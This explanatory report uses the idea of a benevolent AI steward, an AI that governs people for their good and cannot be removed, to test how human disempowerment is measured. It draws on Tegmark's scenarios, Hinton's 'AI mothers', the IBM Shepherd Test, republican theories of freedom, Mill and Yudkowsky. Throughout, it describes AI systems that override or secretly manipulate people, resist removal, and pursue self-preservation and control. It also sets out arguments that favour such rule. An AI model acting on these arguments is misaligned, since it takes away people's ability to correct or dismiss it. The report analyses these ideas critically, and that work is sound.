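# Benevolent AI stewardship as a test of how human disempowerment is measured

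## What is a benevolent AI steward, and who has proposed or feared one?

A benevolent AI steward is an artificial intelligence that governs people for their own good and that they cannot overrule or remove. Nobody has built one. The idea comes from speculation about machines far more capable than people, and computer scientists, philosophers and entrepreneurs have described versions of it for more than fifty years, some with hope and others with dread. It is a hard case for any measure of whether people are losing control of their societies to AI, because people under a steward would live well but have no such control.

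The physicist Max Tegmark describes life under such a steward in *Life 3.0* (2017), in a scenario he calls the benevolent dictator. A single superintelligent AI runs the world. It has abolished poverty and disease, and its machines make everything people need. It has divided the Earth into sectors devoted to learning, art, pleasure, wildlife, various religions and other things, and people can move freely between them. Everybody wears a bracelet through which the AI can watch, punish, sedate or kill them. Nobody in any sector may harm others, make weapons or build a rival superintelligence. The AI also limits how many children people have. Everybody knows all this, most people approve, and most find their lives fulfilling. Some wish humans had more freedom to shape their society, but they keep quiet because they know challenging the machine would be suicidal.

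Influence is people's ability, alone or together, to change what happens to their society through their choices. Voters who replace a government have it, and so do workers whose strike changes a law. Welfare is how well people's lives go in health, wealth, safety and contentment, whoever brings that about. Disempowerment is loss of influence, whether or not welfare also falls. By these definitions, the residents of the benevolent dictatorship have very high welfare and are almost completely disempowered. A resident can choose the beach over the lecture hall, but she and all her neighbours together could not change the limit on children or who enforces it.

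If millions of residents moved to the wildlife sector, the AI would presumably enlarge it, since it wants them to enjoy themselves. But their choices would have this effect only as long as the AI cared what they liked, and they have no way to make it care. Anyone designing a measure of disempowerment has to decide whether such an effect counts as influence.

### Pets, sovereigns and zookeepers

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave the idea its best-known form in 1970 when he said of computers, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Darrach (1970) quoted him in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Minsky predicted that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away, while other researchers thought fifteen years more likely. Both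 forecasts were badly wrong, but the reasoning about control does not depend on the date. Darrach wrote that economic planners would gradually delegate their decisions to computers for speed and economy, and that generals and diplomats would follow. By then, nobody could simply switch the computers off. Minsky compared switching off a system that runs a country's economy to cutting off its food supply, and added that doing so would leave the Americans at the mercy of the Russians. If the computers got control, he said, people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the machines allowed it.

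In Minsky's story, people first lose control through convenience, without any malice on the computers' part, and are treated kindly afterward only if they are lucky. This is close to the present-day theory of gradual disempowerment, which holds that people lose influence step by step as societies come to need them less.

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak welcomed the same prospect in 2015. At a technology forum in Austin, Texas, he predicted that robots would be in charge in some hundreds of years, that they would treat people much as people treat dogs, and that this would "turn out really good for humans" (Snyder 2015, *Apple’s co-founder*). The idea had once frightened him, but he came to believe that machines that clever would know they had to preserve nature, which includes humans. According to ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets*, he said people want "to be the family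 pet and be taken care of all the time", and he had started feeding his own dog steak and chicken with this future in mind. Elon Musk had meanwhile used the comparison as a warning, saying that robots would treat people like "pet Labradors". Wozniak's reasons for optimism all concern how well the owner will treat the pet, whereas the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, objects that "The pets of kind owners are still pets".

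This leaves open what sort of machine the owner would be. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, sorts advanced AI into four "castes" in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014). An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts in the world on its own, with an open-ended mandate and possibly very long-range aims. A tool has no goals of its own and works more like ordinary software.

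A steward is a kind of sovereign, but most sovereigns would not be stewards. *Superintelligence 15*, a guide to the chapter for an online reading group, counts even an AI that holds an office job and makes its own decisions there as a sovereign. The guide also separates how far an AI pursues goals from oversight, the degree to which humans have an ongoing say in what it does. A sovereign has little oversight, but it could be kind or unkind.

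Bostrom saw little difference between genies and sovereigns. If a genie follows the intention behind a command rather than its wording, and someone tells it once to look after everyone forever, it would from then on behave much as a sovereign does. He also did not think it obvious that obedient machines are safer, since what they do depends on whoever gives the orders. *Superintelligence 15* adds some practical drawbacks of keeping a say in what the machine does. A machine that waits for consent can move no faster than the people who give it, and rivals that don't wait may outcompete it. Previews of its plans may also help less than one would hope, because a genie that has misunderstood what people value will not know which details of a proposed future to point out. Well-meaning people could end up with a steward by giving up a little oversight at a time, each time in return for some benefit.

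The benevolent dictator is one of twelve scenarios in Tegmark's book, which Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarised for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that he helped to found. Several of the others change one feature of the dictatorship:

- The zookeeper is an all-powerful AI that keeps some humans around, who feel that it treats them like zoo animals and lament their fate. It has the dictator's power. Tegmark calls the dictator's Earth a "highly enriched zoo environment", so the two differ mainly in the quality of the enclosure.
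- The protector god has the same power and hides. It intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of being in control, and many of them doubt that it exists.
- The gatekeeper does nothing except stop anyone from building another superintelligence. Humans run everything else, and the AI would not step in to prevent great suffering or even their extinction.
- The enslaved god is a superintelligence that humans confine and use to produce technology and wealth, for good or ill depending on who controls it.

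Tegmark also imagines what people would complain about under the benevolent dictator, and only some of the complaints concern influence. People who resent the limit on children or the ban on weapons object to rules they had no part in making. Others find life pleasant but pointless because the AI has already made every discovery and will provide any invention they ask for. They would be just as unhappy if an elected government had the same AI, so their complaint is about welfare rather than influence.

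### Hinton's AI mothers

Minsky feared benevolent AI stewardship and Wozniak looked forward to it, but Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, has gone further and recommended something like it. In August 2025, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, he urged technology companies to give their models "maternal instincts". *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports his argument that any clever AI agent will soon acquire two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. Hinton thinks people's attempts to dominate AI will fail once it is much cleverer than they are, so they should instead seek a relationship in which it wants them to thrive. He said of such an AI, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." He knows of one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, "a mother being controlled by her baby". He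 expects most AI mothers to keep the maternal instinct because they would not want people to die.

Hinton has kept to the proposal in 2026. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026), a March update of an article from the previous August, quotes him as saying, "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies." His premise there too is that humans will not be able to control a superintelligence. He made the case again on Canadian radio in February, according to *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles* (Boran, 2026). Boran also reports that he wants AI to be a mother to people and not their assistant, because they could dismiss an assistant, but "you can't fire your mother".

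How that remark sounds depends on whether one accepts its premise that people will lose the power to dismiss a superintelligence whatever they do. If they will, they give up nothing more by having an AI they cannot dismiss, and only its goodwill is left to secure. Someone who thinks people could keep that power will hear a proposal to give it up. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher and an old friend of Hinton's, seems to hold this second view, since she answered him by calling for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Boran, drawing on the philosopher Paul Thagard, doubts that a machine could really care, because human maternal instinct depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack. A machine could at best simulate caring, and it might stop when its incentives changed. She also thinks the metaphor is sexist, and would rather have governance and accountability than a motherly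 machine.

Hinton describes a mother "controlled" by her baby, but the baby's control depends entirely on her wish to look after it. She gets up when it cries, and if she lost that wish, the crying would achieve nothing. The residents of the benevolent dictatorship are in the same position when the AI enlarges a sector that they have crowded into.

### The shepherd test

Hinton's hopes depend on how a stronger mind treats weaker ones. Three IBM researchers, Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025), propose a test of that relationship in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*. They call it the Shepherd Test, after the herder who cares for, protects and sometimes culls a flock, and model it on how humans treat animals, which mixes affection with use. An AI passes if it cares for less intelligent agents, manipulates and controls them, uses them for its own long-term ends even when this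 harms them, and can give a moral justification for doing so.

Their formal version gives the AI a score between 0 and 1 on each of four quantities:

- *I*, how far it uses the weaker agents for its own goals
- *C*, how far it controls their actions
- *K*, how much care it gives them without direct benefit to itself
- *P*, how much priority it puts on its own preservation

The AI passes if every score reaches its threshold. The thresholds for *I*, *C* and *P* must be well above 0.5, and the threshold for *K* lies between two bounds to which the paper assigns no values. Moral justification, which is central to the verbal version, has no score, and self-preservation takes its place. Bouneffouf and colleagues report no experiment, but they illustrate the test with a household robot that shares a home with a simple cleaning robot, a toy robot that keeps breaking down and a simulated pet. The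 household robot earns reward only for how well the household runs, and observers would watch whether it helps the others, restricts them or lets them fail.

A steward fits this scheme awkwardly. One with strong control (*C* = 0.9) and great care (*K* = 0.9) that uses people for no purpose of its own (*I* = 0.1) fails because it does not exploit anybody. A ruler that farmed people and looked after them moderately well could pass. That would make sense if passing were a danger signal, and Bouneffouf and colleagues do describe it as crossing a potentially dangerous threshold. But they also write that an AI that passes would see the ethical risk in "domesticating" humans, by manipulating their preferences or restricting their autonomy, and would avoid it. It is hard to see how an AI could avoid this and still score well above 0.5 on control.

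Even with a repaired formula, the scores would pose a further problem for the study of influence. All four describe what the AI does, and none depends on whether people could overrule it or get rid of it. Control is the most relevant score, but Tegmark's dictator leaves people free to spend their days as they please, so it might score only modestly there.

### Four things to keep apart

Writers on this subject tend not to distinguish four features that can vary independently: how kind the AI is, whether it decides or obeys, whether people can remove it, and whether they chose it. The scenarios differ on these features as follows.

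| Scenario | Is it kind to people? | Does it decide or obey? | Can people remove it? | Who chose it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers with human pets | Perhaps, by luck | Decides | No | Nobody; people drifted into dependence |
| Benevolent dictator | Yes | Decides | No | Its builders |
| Zookeeper | Hardly | Decides | No | Left open |
| Protector god | Yes | Decides, in secret | No | Its builders |
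| Gatekeeper | Indifferent | Decides one matter only | No | Its builders |
| Enslaved god | Depends on its controllers | Obeys them | Its controllers keep it confined | Its controllers |
| AI mother | Yes | Decides, with the "baby" in mind | No | Its developers |

A steward's kindness largely determines people's welfare, and it is the feature that Wozniak and Hinton care about most. But it has very little effect on how much influence people have, as the examples of the dictator and the zookeeper together show. Whether obedience protects that influence depends on whom the AI obeys. An AI that carries out the wishes of one person or company leaves everyone else about as powerless as a sovereign would.

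Removal works differently, because people can hold the power to remove an AI without using it. An AI might make every public decision year after year and still leave people considerable influence, provided that they could dismiss it and manage without it. Minsky worried about the second condition, because a country might keep the off switch but depend on the AI too much to use it. The reverse can also happen. Nobody can remove the gatekeeper, but people still govern themselves in everything except the one matter it polices.

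An AI that governs people for their good is a steward if they cannot overrule or remove it, whether or not they chose it. People easily confuse choosing a ruler with controlling one. In Tegmark's story, the AI that becomes the benevolent dictator takes power because its builders decide to relinquish control to it, once they have worked out how to make it want a flourishing human society. Everyone else comes under its rule without having chosen it. Even if the whole world had voted for it, the voters would have given up their influence by doing so, and their grandchildren would not have had a vote.

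A benevolent steward is useful for testing measures of disempowerment because it separates welfare from influence, which usually rise and fall together. People who can vote out a government, go on strike or take their employer to court usually use those powers to get better treatment, and people who lose them are often treated worse. A researcher who tracked only incomes, life expectancy and reported contentment would therefore detect many losses of influence indirectly. Under a steward, those figures would be at record levels, and she would conclude that nothing had gone wrong. This casts doubt on the validity of her measure, meaning whether it tracks what she says it does. Under the protector god, people would even tell a survey that they felt in control. To detect the loss, she would need evidence about what would happen if people wanted something for their society that the AI did not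 want for them.

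## Is anything lost if everyone is well cared for?

Philosophers disagree about whether people looked after by a kind ruler are any worse off for having no influence. They debated this long before computers existed, using kings, slave owners and God as examples.

### The kind owner's pets

Sparrow takes his objection to a friendly superintelligence from Philip Pettit, who has done most to revive the republican idea of freedom. On the more familiar idea, negative liberty, you are free when nobody prevents you from doing as you choose. Republicans think you are also unfree if somebody could stop you whenever they liked, even if they never do, because you act only with their permission. Pettit calls the freedom republicans want non-domination.

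According to Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when the one who interferes can choose at will whether to do so, and nothing forces the decision to follow the interests of the people affected as they themselves see them. A master who leaves his slaves alone all day still dominates them, because he could interfere whenever he chose. A democratic state interferes with its citizens when it taxes them, but it does not dominate them so long as they can effectively contest what it does.

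A superintelligence could interfere in any human choice, and nobody could make it answer for doing so. It therefore meets all three of Pettit's conditions, and none of them mentions kindness. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out the resulting argument in steps:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If so, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. If they should not want anything to dominate them, they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.
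4. So they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow argues that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, in response to the objection that a friendly AI's power would not be arbitrary if it interfered only in people's interests. On this view, power used in people's interests is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it, because otherwise they lose their freedom as soon as the powerful party decides they should.

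A better-behaved AI might ask people what they want and then carry it out, leaving the lawmaking to them. Sparrow sees some merit in this, and he does not object to AI as a tool for human ends. But republican theorists think a government must listen and justify itself, and that citizens who remain unconvinced must be able to check it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power, in which case it would consult people only for as long as it wanted to.

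Sparrow grants that a machine that could never want to act against people's interests would preserve human freedom. But he doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, and he warns that a machine with a fixed idea of people's interests might come to disagree with them about what those interests are. He also questions whether something that cannot form certain desires is an agent. Luck replies that a decent person cannot form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, yet is still an agent. It seems to me that the bigger problem is Sparrow's concession that such a machine would preserve freedom. In later work, Pettit describes the interference that matters as interference that the person affected does not control, and people do not control a machine merely because its builders once fixed its motives.

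Sparrow also uses what Pettit calls the eyeball test: citizens who do not dominate one another can look each other in the eye, even when one is rich and the other poor. Sparrow argues that people could not do this with a superintelligence. Sparrow expects them to pander to it, as dogs work to please whoever feeds them, and to find it hard to make plans while they worry about how it will respond. The test is weak evidence of domination because it directly shows only whether people feel dominated. It shows whether they are dominated only if they usually judge their relationships correctly. Everybody living under Tegmark's protector god would pass the test even if it dominated them, because it hides.

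### A good God

Luck tests Sparrow's argument by replacing the friendly superintelligence in its third step with God, conceived as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. Such a God could interfere in any human choice. The interference would be for the best, but people would not control it. God might consult them, but they could not overthrow God if they disliked the result, and they could hardly look God in the eye as an equal. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should also hope that there is no God. People who would like God to exist, whether or not they believe God does, must reject one of the steps.

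The argument challenges people who find Sparrow convincing but see nothing sinister in a good God. A stubborn republican can accept its conclusion, and it won't persuade someone who never wanted there to be a God. Pettit wrote that perhaps only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the free republic he describes, which Luck takes as a hint that Pettit's intuitions may differ from Sparrow's.

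Luck rejects the claim that people should want to be free, at least if that means as free as possible. He describes two futures. In the first, humanity has a superintelligence that cannot act against human interests. New technology makes people decadent and fearful, and to protect their luxuries they attack every other civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to building one. In time they destroy or dominate all sentient life. The second future is the same until the attack, which the AI prevents because it can act against human interests when appropriate. The second future is plainly better, even though only its AI dominates people.

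Luck concludes from this that people should want to be optimally free, meaning as free as they can be while something remains that could dominate them for the right reasons. A good dominator would weigh the loss of freedom each time it considered intervening, so it would not step in when a parent scolds a child slightly too harshly, but it would when a parent burns a child with a cigarette. Luck finds a precedent in the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should be able to dominate their children because taking that power away entirely would deprive the children of care and intimacy. She asks only that parents raise them in the least dominating way.

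The two futures justify giving an AI much less power than a steward would have. Luck's AI overrules people who are about to do terrible harm to others, which most people who care about liberty already accept as a reason to interfere, whereas a steward overrules people for their own good. Stopping one war also does not require running a society. Tegmark's gatekeeper polices a single matter, and an AI that policed one more could stop the attack while people governed themselves in everything else. The comparison with parents does not help much either, since children grow up and their parents' power ends. Luck acknowledges that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are, and he does not argue that humanity is too immature to govern itself.

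He and Sparrow agree that people would be less free under a friendly superintelligence. But he says that if such a machine were bad, the loss of freedom would not be the reason, provided the machine were the right kind of agent. He is not particularly confident that it would be.

### Power that nobody uses

Other critics dispute Pettit's account of freedom itself. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defend a version of negative liberty in which your freedom depends on how likely others are to prevent you from doing things, separately or in combination. Power matters to them because people who have it tend to use it. A tyrant who jails his critics makes it impossible to both speak your mind and stay out of prison, so you lose that combination even if you never speak. But power that its owner will almost certainly never use takes away almost no freedom. Kramer imagines a gentle giant, far stronger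 and cleverer than his neighbours, who could rule them but hates the idea and lives quietly by himself. The neighbours are unfree on Pettit's view, but Kramer thinks they are about as free as they would be without the giant.

Niko Kolodny argues that a large enough group of your neighbours could, if they joined forces, do to you whatever the giant could. If the mere capacity to interfere amounts to domination, then such groups dominate everyone in every society, and no constitution can end this, because constitutions work only while enough people uphold them. Kolodny suspects that people really object to standing below others in a hierarchy. It isn't clear that this objection applies to machines. People resent being ranked below other people but not being weaker than a storm, and an AI might seem to its subjects more like a person or more like a storm.

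These criticisms weaken the claim that a superintelligence would enslave people simply by being able to. They are a much weaker defense of a steward, because a steward uses its power. Tegmark's dictator actually limits how many children people have, so residents who want more children than it permits are unfree by Kramer's standard as well as Pettit's, and they have lost their influence on either account.

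The giant governs nothing, so his neighbours' votes still decide what happens in their village, although he could stop that. They therefore have influence but not non-domination, and anyone who builds a mathematical measure of either has to decide whether the giant's presence should lower the villagers' score.

### If influence matters only for what it brings

The simplest case for the steward is that influence has no value of its own. On this view, something is good or bad for people only if it makes their lives go better or worse, and influence does this only through its effects. It protects people from bad rulers, helps rulers learn what people need, and lets some people enjoy taking part. A steward would provide the protection, would already know what people need, and could set up committees for those who enjoy taking part, so on this view nobody would lose anything. Someone who holds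 this view can still strongly defend elections in the world as it is, because real rulers may be bad. The scenario removes that reason by stipulating that the steward stays kind.

John Stuart Mill's *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) responds to an older form of the argument, that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. Mill was willing to concede that such a despot could provide good laws, honest officials and light taxes. He considered this a great deal to concede, since the despot would need to be all-seeing and has only twenty-four hours in a day. A superintelligence would be less constrained by these limits. Mill objected that even a successful despotism would leave one superhuman mind "managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people".

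Mill argued that hardly anyone thinks hard about matters they cannot affect. Under a good despot, people would know public affairs only as someone who has never handled a tool knows a craft. Their sympathies would shrink too, because a person who has nothing to do for his country stops caring about it. They would turn to material comfort and then to amusement. He even held that in a fairly advanced country a good despotism does more harm than a bad one, because it saps the energy people need to resist. His example was Rome, where he thought the mild rule of Augustus had prepared the people for Tiberius.

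Mill is making a claim about cause and effect, but he supports it only with broad historical generalizations, some of which, like his remarks on "Oriental" peoples, are mere prejudice. The Roman case also depends on the good despot dying and a bad one succeeding him, which a machine might avoid. One could study whether people in such a position really lose their skills. Mill's objection also differs in kind from Sparrow's, because it concerns what powerlessness does to people. If a steward kept them curious, able and public-spirited, most of his complaint would no longer apply, and a defender of the welfare view could answer the rest by counting character among the things that make a life go well.

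Mill argued that any education that makes people more than machines will, in the long run, make them claim control of their own actions. If a steward succeeded in developing its subjects through education, they would therefore want its rule to end.

Mill also considered a despot who allows a free press, local self-government and elected councils but keeps the final say. He thought this would remove many of the evils of despotism but create a new difficulty. Sooner or later most people will oppose something the despot wants. If he gives way, he has become a constitutional king, whom the people can overrule but not remove. If he refuses, he must either suppress them or face a lasting conflict that he will eventually lose. An AI might never lose, so the people could not count on winning as they do in Mill's account. The citizens would also know that they held their liberties "on sufferance",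 like slaves of an indulgent master, which is close to the objection Pettit's followers make.

### Nozick's machine

Robert Nozick's 1974 experience machine is the standard argument against the view that only the way life feels matters. The machine would stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be living an ideal life, writing a great novel or falling in love, and you could not tell the difference. If that view were right, you should plug in, but most people don't want to. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84% of participants in Weijers's 2014 study rejected the machine, as did 71% of those whom Hindriks and Douven gave a shorter version in 2018.

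Philosophers dispute what these answers show. People may be wary of a strange machine, or may simply prefer the life they already have. Philosophy Break's *Does Nozick's Experience Machine Refute Hedonism?* describes the philosopher Lorenzo Buscicchi's reversed version, in which a credible source tells you that you are in the machine now and offers you the unknown reality outside. Someone who would refuse to plug in but also hesitate to unplug is moved by more than a love of reality. *In Defense of Happiness* defends hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly, against the thought experiment. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, questions the usual assumption that the machine is a problem only for hedonism and not for theories based on people's desires.

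Even if the argument against hedonism succeeds, it is a weak objection to a steward. The residents of Tegmark's benevolent dictatorship are not deceived, and they write real novels and have real friends. One reason Nozick gave for staying out of the machine, reproduced in the University of Notre Dame's *The Experience Machine*, was that people want to stay open to contact with a deeper reality, and nothing in the dictatorship prevents that. Anyone who counts health, wealth and safety as parts of welfare, besides contentment, already rejects hedonism. The thought experiment applies most directly to the protector god, whose subjects wrongly believe that they steer their world. If it matters to people that their achievements are real, it may also matter to them that their influence is real.

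Defenders of the welfare view can reply that people have good reason to hate powerlessness, because powerless people have nearly always suffered for it. That feeling might persist in the one case where the danger has gone, and then readers' unease about Tegmark's dictator would not be evidence about the value of its rule. This is a fair point, though the same argument would discredit many other feelings, including most people's dislike of being told kind lies.

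### Who is steering?

In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI safety, tries to isolate what a well-treated population might still lack. He discusses the Culture of Iain M. Banks's novels, where beautiful, healthy people live about four hundred years among vast machine intelligences called Minds, which provide whatever people want. Yudkowsky compares the Minds to the lion Aslan in the Narnia books, who beats the White Witch himself while the four children who are supposed to be the heroes just accompany him. He asks readers whether they would not prefer to have the same technology, lifespan, wealth and opportunity with no Minds around to "usurp the role of main character".

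Yudkowsky holds the quality of life fixed and varies only who has the leading part. To the objection that nobody can remove the Minds and keep the wealth, he answers that whoever says this has admitted that the Minds are a drawback they accept to get the wealth. That answer works against anyone who would prefer the same life without the Minds. A convinced welfare theorist will say that she would be indifferent, or that wanting to be the main character is a kind of vanity, and the thought experiment gives her no reason to change her view. One reader commented that the Culture's humans do need the Minds, to protect them from people who would seize power, which is close to Luck's reason for wanting a dominator.

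In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky (2009) imagines an extremely powerful AI that wants you to have at least a million dollars. It forecasts that you will earn $999,750 by your own efforts, so it gives you $250. On one view you made 99.975% of the money, but on another you made no difference, because the AI would have given you the whole million if you had done nothing. Yudkowsky compares this with an AI that gives you a flat million and leaves you to earn what you can. On the second view, this more generous AI interferes less with your life. The amounts below follow from three policies that would fit his example.

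| What you earn yourself | The AI makes up whatever you lack of $1,000,000 | The AI gives $250 whatever you do | The AI gives $1,000,000 whatever you do |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $250 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $500,250 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

If you work hard and earn $999,750, the AI gives you $250 under either of the first two policies, and you end up with $1 million. The policies differ only in what would have happened had you earned less. Under the first, you could have changed the total only by earning more than $1 million. Yudkowsky says that help like this can optimise away the link between a good outcome and your own choices. He adds that people who believe such help is reliable may stop using their own strength. He rejects lying to them about its reliability, because he wants to steer his life, not merely believe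 that he does.

His example concerns one person's income, but the same thing can happen to a society. A town might vote for a cleaner river and get one from a steward that would have cleaned it to the same standard without the vote.

As a remedy, Yudkowsky suggests a world with better rules and no "meddling gods". The rules would be stable and simple enough for people to understand and use for their own purposes, as engineers use gravity. People cannot overrule gravity, but they do not feel governed by it. Under such rules, they could build towns and change their own laws, and their choices would make a difference. But if the maker of the rules could still change them, people would remain at its mercy in Sparrow's sense. If nobody could change the rules, people would have no master, but they would be stuck with any mistakes made at the start.

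### Choosing a steward

Mill thought that even real consent could not settle the matter in a case much like this one. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that a contract by which someone sells himself as a slave should have no force. Others leave a person's voluntary choices alone out of regard for his liberty, but by selling himself he gives up all further use of that liberty, so the reason for respecting his choices does not apply to this one. Mill also doubted whether any agreement, except those about money or its equivalent, should leave a person no freedom to withdraw.

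Mill's argument against letting people sell themselves into slavery counts against a steward but not much against a powerful AI that people can dismiss, because he objected to the permanence of the bargain. A defender of free contract will reply that people make other irrevocable choices, such as having children, and that a liberty nobody may give up is strangely limited. Mill's argument is also about what the law should enforce, and a steward would need no court to enforce its appointment. But both sides agree that a man who sells himself no longer has his liberty. His consent affects only whether anyone has wronged him, and a public vote doesn't fully settle even that, because the majority consents on behalf of the people who voted no.

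Some of these bargains might still be worth making. Sparrow allows that there could be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, so long as they recognise the prospect as "threat rather than promise". Mill accepted dictatorship in an emergency, for a strictly limited time, if the dictator used all his power to remove the obstacles to the nation's freedom. In *The Self-Extinguishing Despot*, Chiu and Taylor find in Mill's work a theory of transition, in which an enlightened despot cultivates virtues such as obedience and industriousness until the people are ready for democracy. Mill made a similar allowance for ruling peoples he considered barbarous, and he spent his career in the East India Company, which ruled many of them. A machine much cleverer than anyone alive could make the same case for ruling everybody, and it too would judge when its subjects were ready.

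### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) tries to avoid the problem by making the machine carry out people's own will. In its opening example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would be obedient but unhelpful, and most of us would say that he really wants box B. Yudkowsky proposes that the first superintelligence should do for humanity what a friend would do for Fred. It would work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up farther together, and it would act where those wishes agree.

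Fred may dislike what his improved self wants. Yudkowsky thinks that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, no other person may claim to be doing his will, because people are too bad at guessing each other's deeper wishes and too fond of interfering for others' good. But he doesn't think a superintelligence should be bound to fulfil a wish that will ruin the person who makes it, so he adds other safeguards. The AI should need more agreement to push humanity towards a particular future than to keep it out of a bad one. It should give civilisation "emergency first aid" without doing humanity's work for it, and it should shut down or ask its programmers if people's wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate. Before anyone sets it irrevocably in motion, a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. Yudkowsky described the essay as already obsolete when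 he published it, and kept some of his changes of mind in the text.

Yudkowsky denied that building an AI to act on humanity's collective volition would hand humanity's destiny to a god, even a humane one. In a message to SL4, an early mailing list on advanced AI, he wrote that the collective volition "is not an external thing" that a separate AI tries to satisfy. He saw the AI's decisions as humanity's own, reached in an unusual way. Pettit would presumably disagree. Luck quotes him as saying that anyone who imposes their own interpretation of your interests, and discounts yours as inferior, interferes according to their own will.

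In this report's terms, whether anything is lost depends on how much people's actual choices count. Under extrapolated volition, a population with different hopes would get a different outcome, but what people decide matters much less. A large majority could vote against one of the AI's measures, and the AI could keep it in place because it predicted that they would come to regret the vote. Yudkowsky gives present decisions some weight, and he expects that weight to grow until people are wise enough for their direct vote to settle things. If that happens, the AI will have been a temporary guardian, as Mill's dictator was meant to be. Otherwise, people will go on living under a steward that believes it is obeying them.

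A further worry is that the majority could mistreat minorities. When one questioner objected that the scheme could coerce people like him, Yudkowsky admitted that a selfish 80% might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He would not write in a list of rights to prevent this, because then the programmers would be deciding for everyone. Instead, he proposed a Last Judge, who could refuse to start the machine but could not steer it.

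### Losing influence and being worse off

Nearly everyone in this dispute accepts that people under a steward have lost influence. They disagree about whether that is bad, and why.

| Position | Have people lost influence? | Is the loss bad? |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | Yes | Yes, however well the AI treats them |
| Luck | Yes, along with some freedom | Not if the AI interferes only when that is right |
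| Carter and Kramer | Yes, since the steward really governs | Their theory of freedom does not settle it |
| Influence matters only for what it brings | Yes | No, while the care lasts |
| Mill | Yes | Yes, mainly for what it does to people's minds, except as a short emergency measure |
| Yudkowsky on steering one's own future | Yes, unless the AI only sets stable rules | Yes, even at the same quality of life |
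| Yudkowsky on extrapolated volition | He would say no, as the AI carries out humanity's own will | He would prefer it to doing nothing, and wants people to vote directly in the end |

The two columns need different kinds of evidence. Whether the residents of the benevolent dictatorship could change the limit on children is a factual question that someone could, in principle, settle by finding out what would happen if they all tried. That would not show whether it matters that they can't, because the answer depends on what is worth wanting, and people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about that.

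The residents' lack of a say does not mean that they are suffering. Losing influence is not always bad, either. The raiders in Luck's second future lose the power to destroy other civilisations, and few people would want to give it back to them. Even someone who cares only about welfare has reason to measure influence accurately, because influence can protect people when a ruler's goodwill is uncertain.

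## What happened where people were well provided for and had little say?

Nobody has lived under an AI steward, but people have lived comfortably under rulers they did not choose, and nursing home residents have had staff run their days. Economists have also measured what people will give up to make a decision themselves.

### A rich monarchy and a poorer democracy

Kuwait is an oil-rich monarchy on the Persian Gulf. Sri Lanka is much poorer and elects its president and parliament. The Human Development Index (HDI) gives a rough comparison of welfare in the two countries. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes the index and describes it in *Global Human Development Progress Derailed, UN Development Programme warns* as a measure of health, education and income. The nearest equivalent for influence is the electoral democracy index from V-Dem, a research institute at the University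 of Gothenburg. It runs from 0 to 1, and a country scores high if its people choose their rulers in clean elections and are free to organise and speak.

| | Kuwait | Sri Lanka |
|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index | 0.852 (52nd) | 0.779 (91st) |
| Life expectancy at birth | 80.4 years | 77.9 years |
| Schooling a child can expect | 15.9 years | 12.7 years |
| Schooling the average adult has had | 7.6 years | 10.9 years |
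| National income per person | $56,612 | $13,908 |
| Electoral democracy index | 0.14 (163rd of 179) | 0.78 (33rd of 179) |

Kuwait ranks about 40 places above Sri Lanka on welfare and 130 places below it on electoral democracy. Kuwait's welfare figures are for 2023, from UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex HDI Table* (2025). Sri Lanka's are for 2025, from the edition UNDP released in December 2026, as reported in Tamil by the Sri Lankan news site Battinews (2026). Both democracy scores are for 2025, from V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026*. The two-year mismatch in the welfare figures probably matters little, because the HDI gap between the two countries is 0.073. Sri Lanka's HDI rose by 0.003 in the latest year and the global HDI by only 0.001, according to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026*.

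UNDP turns each of the three ingredients into a score between 0 and 1 and takes their geometric mean:

HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

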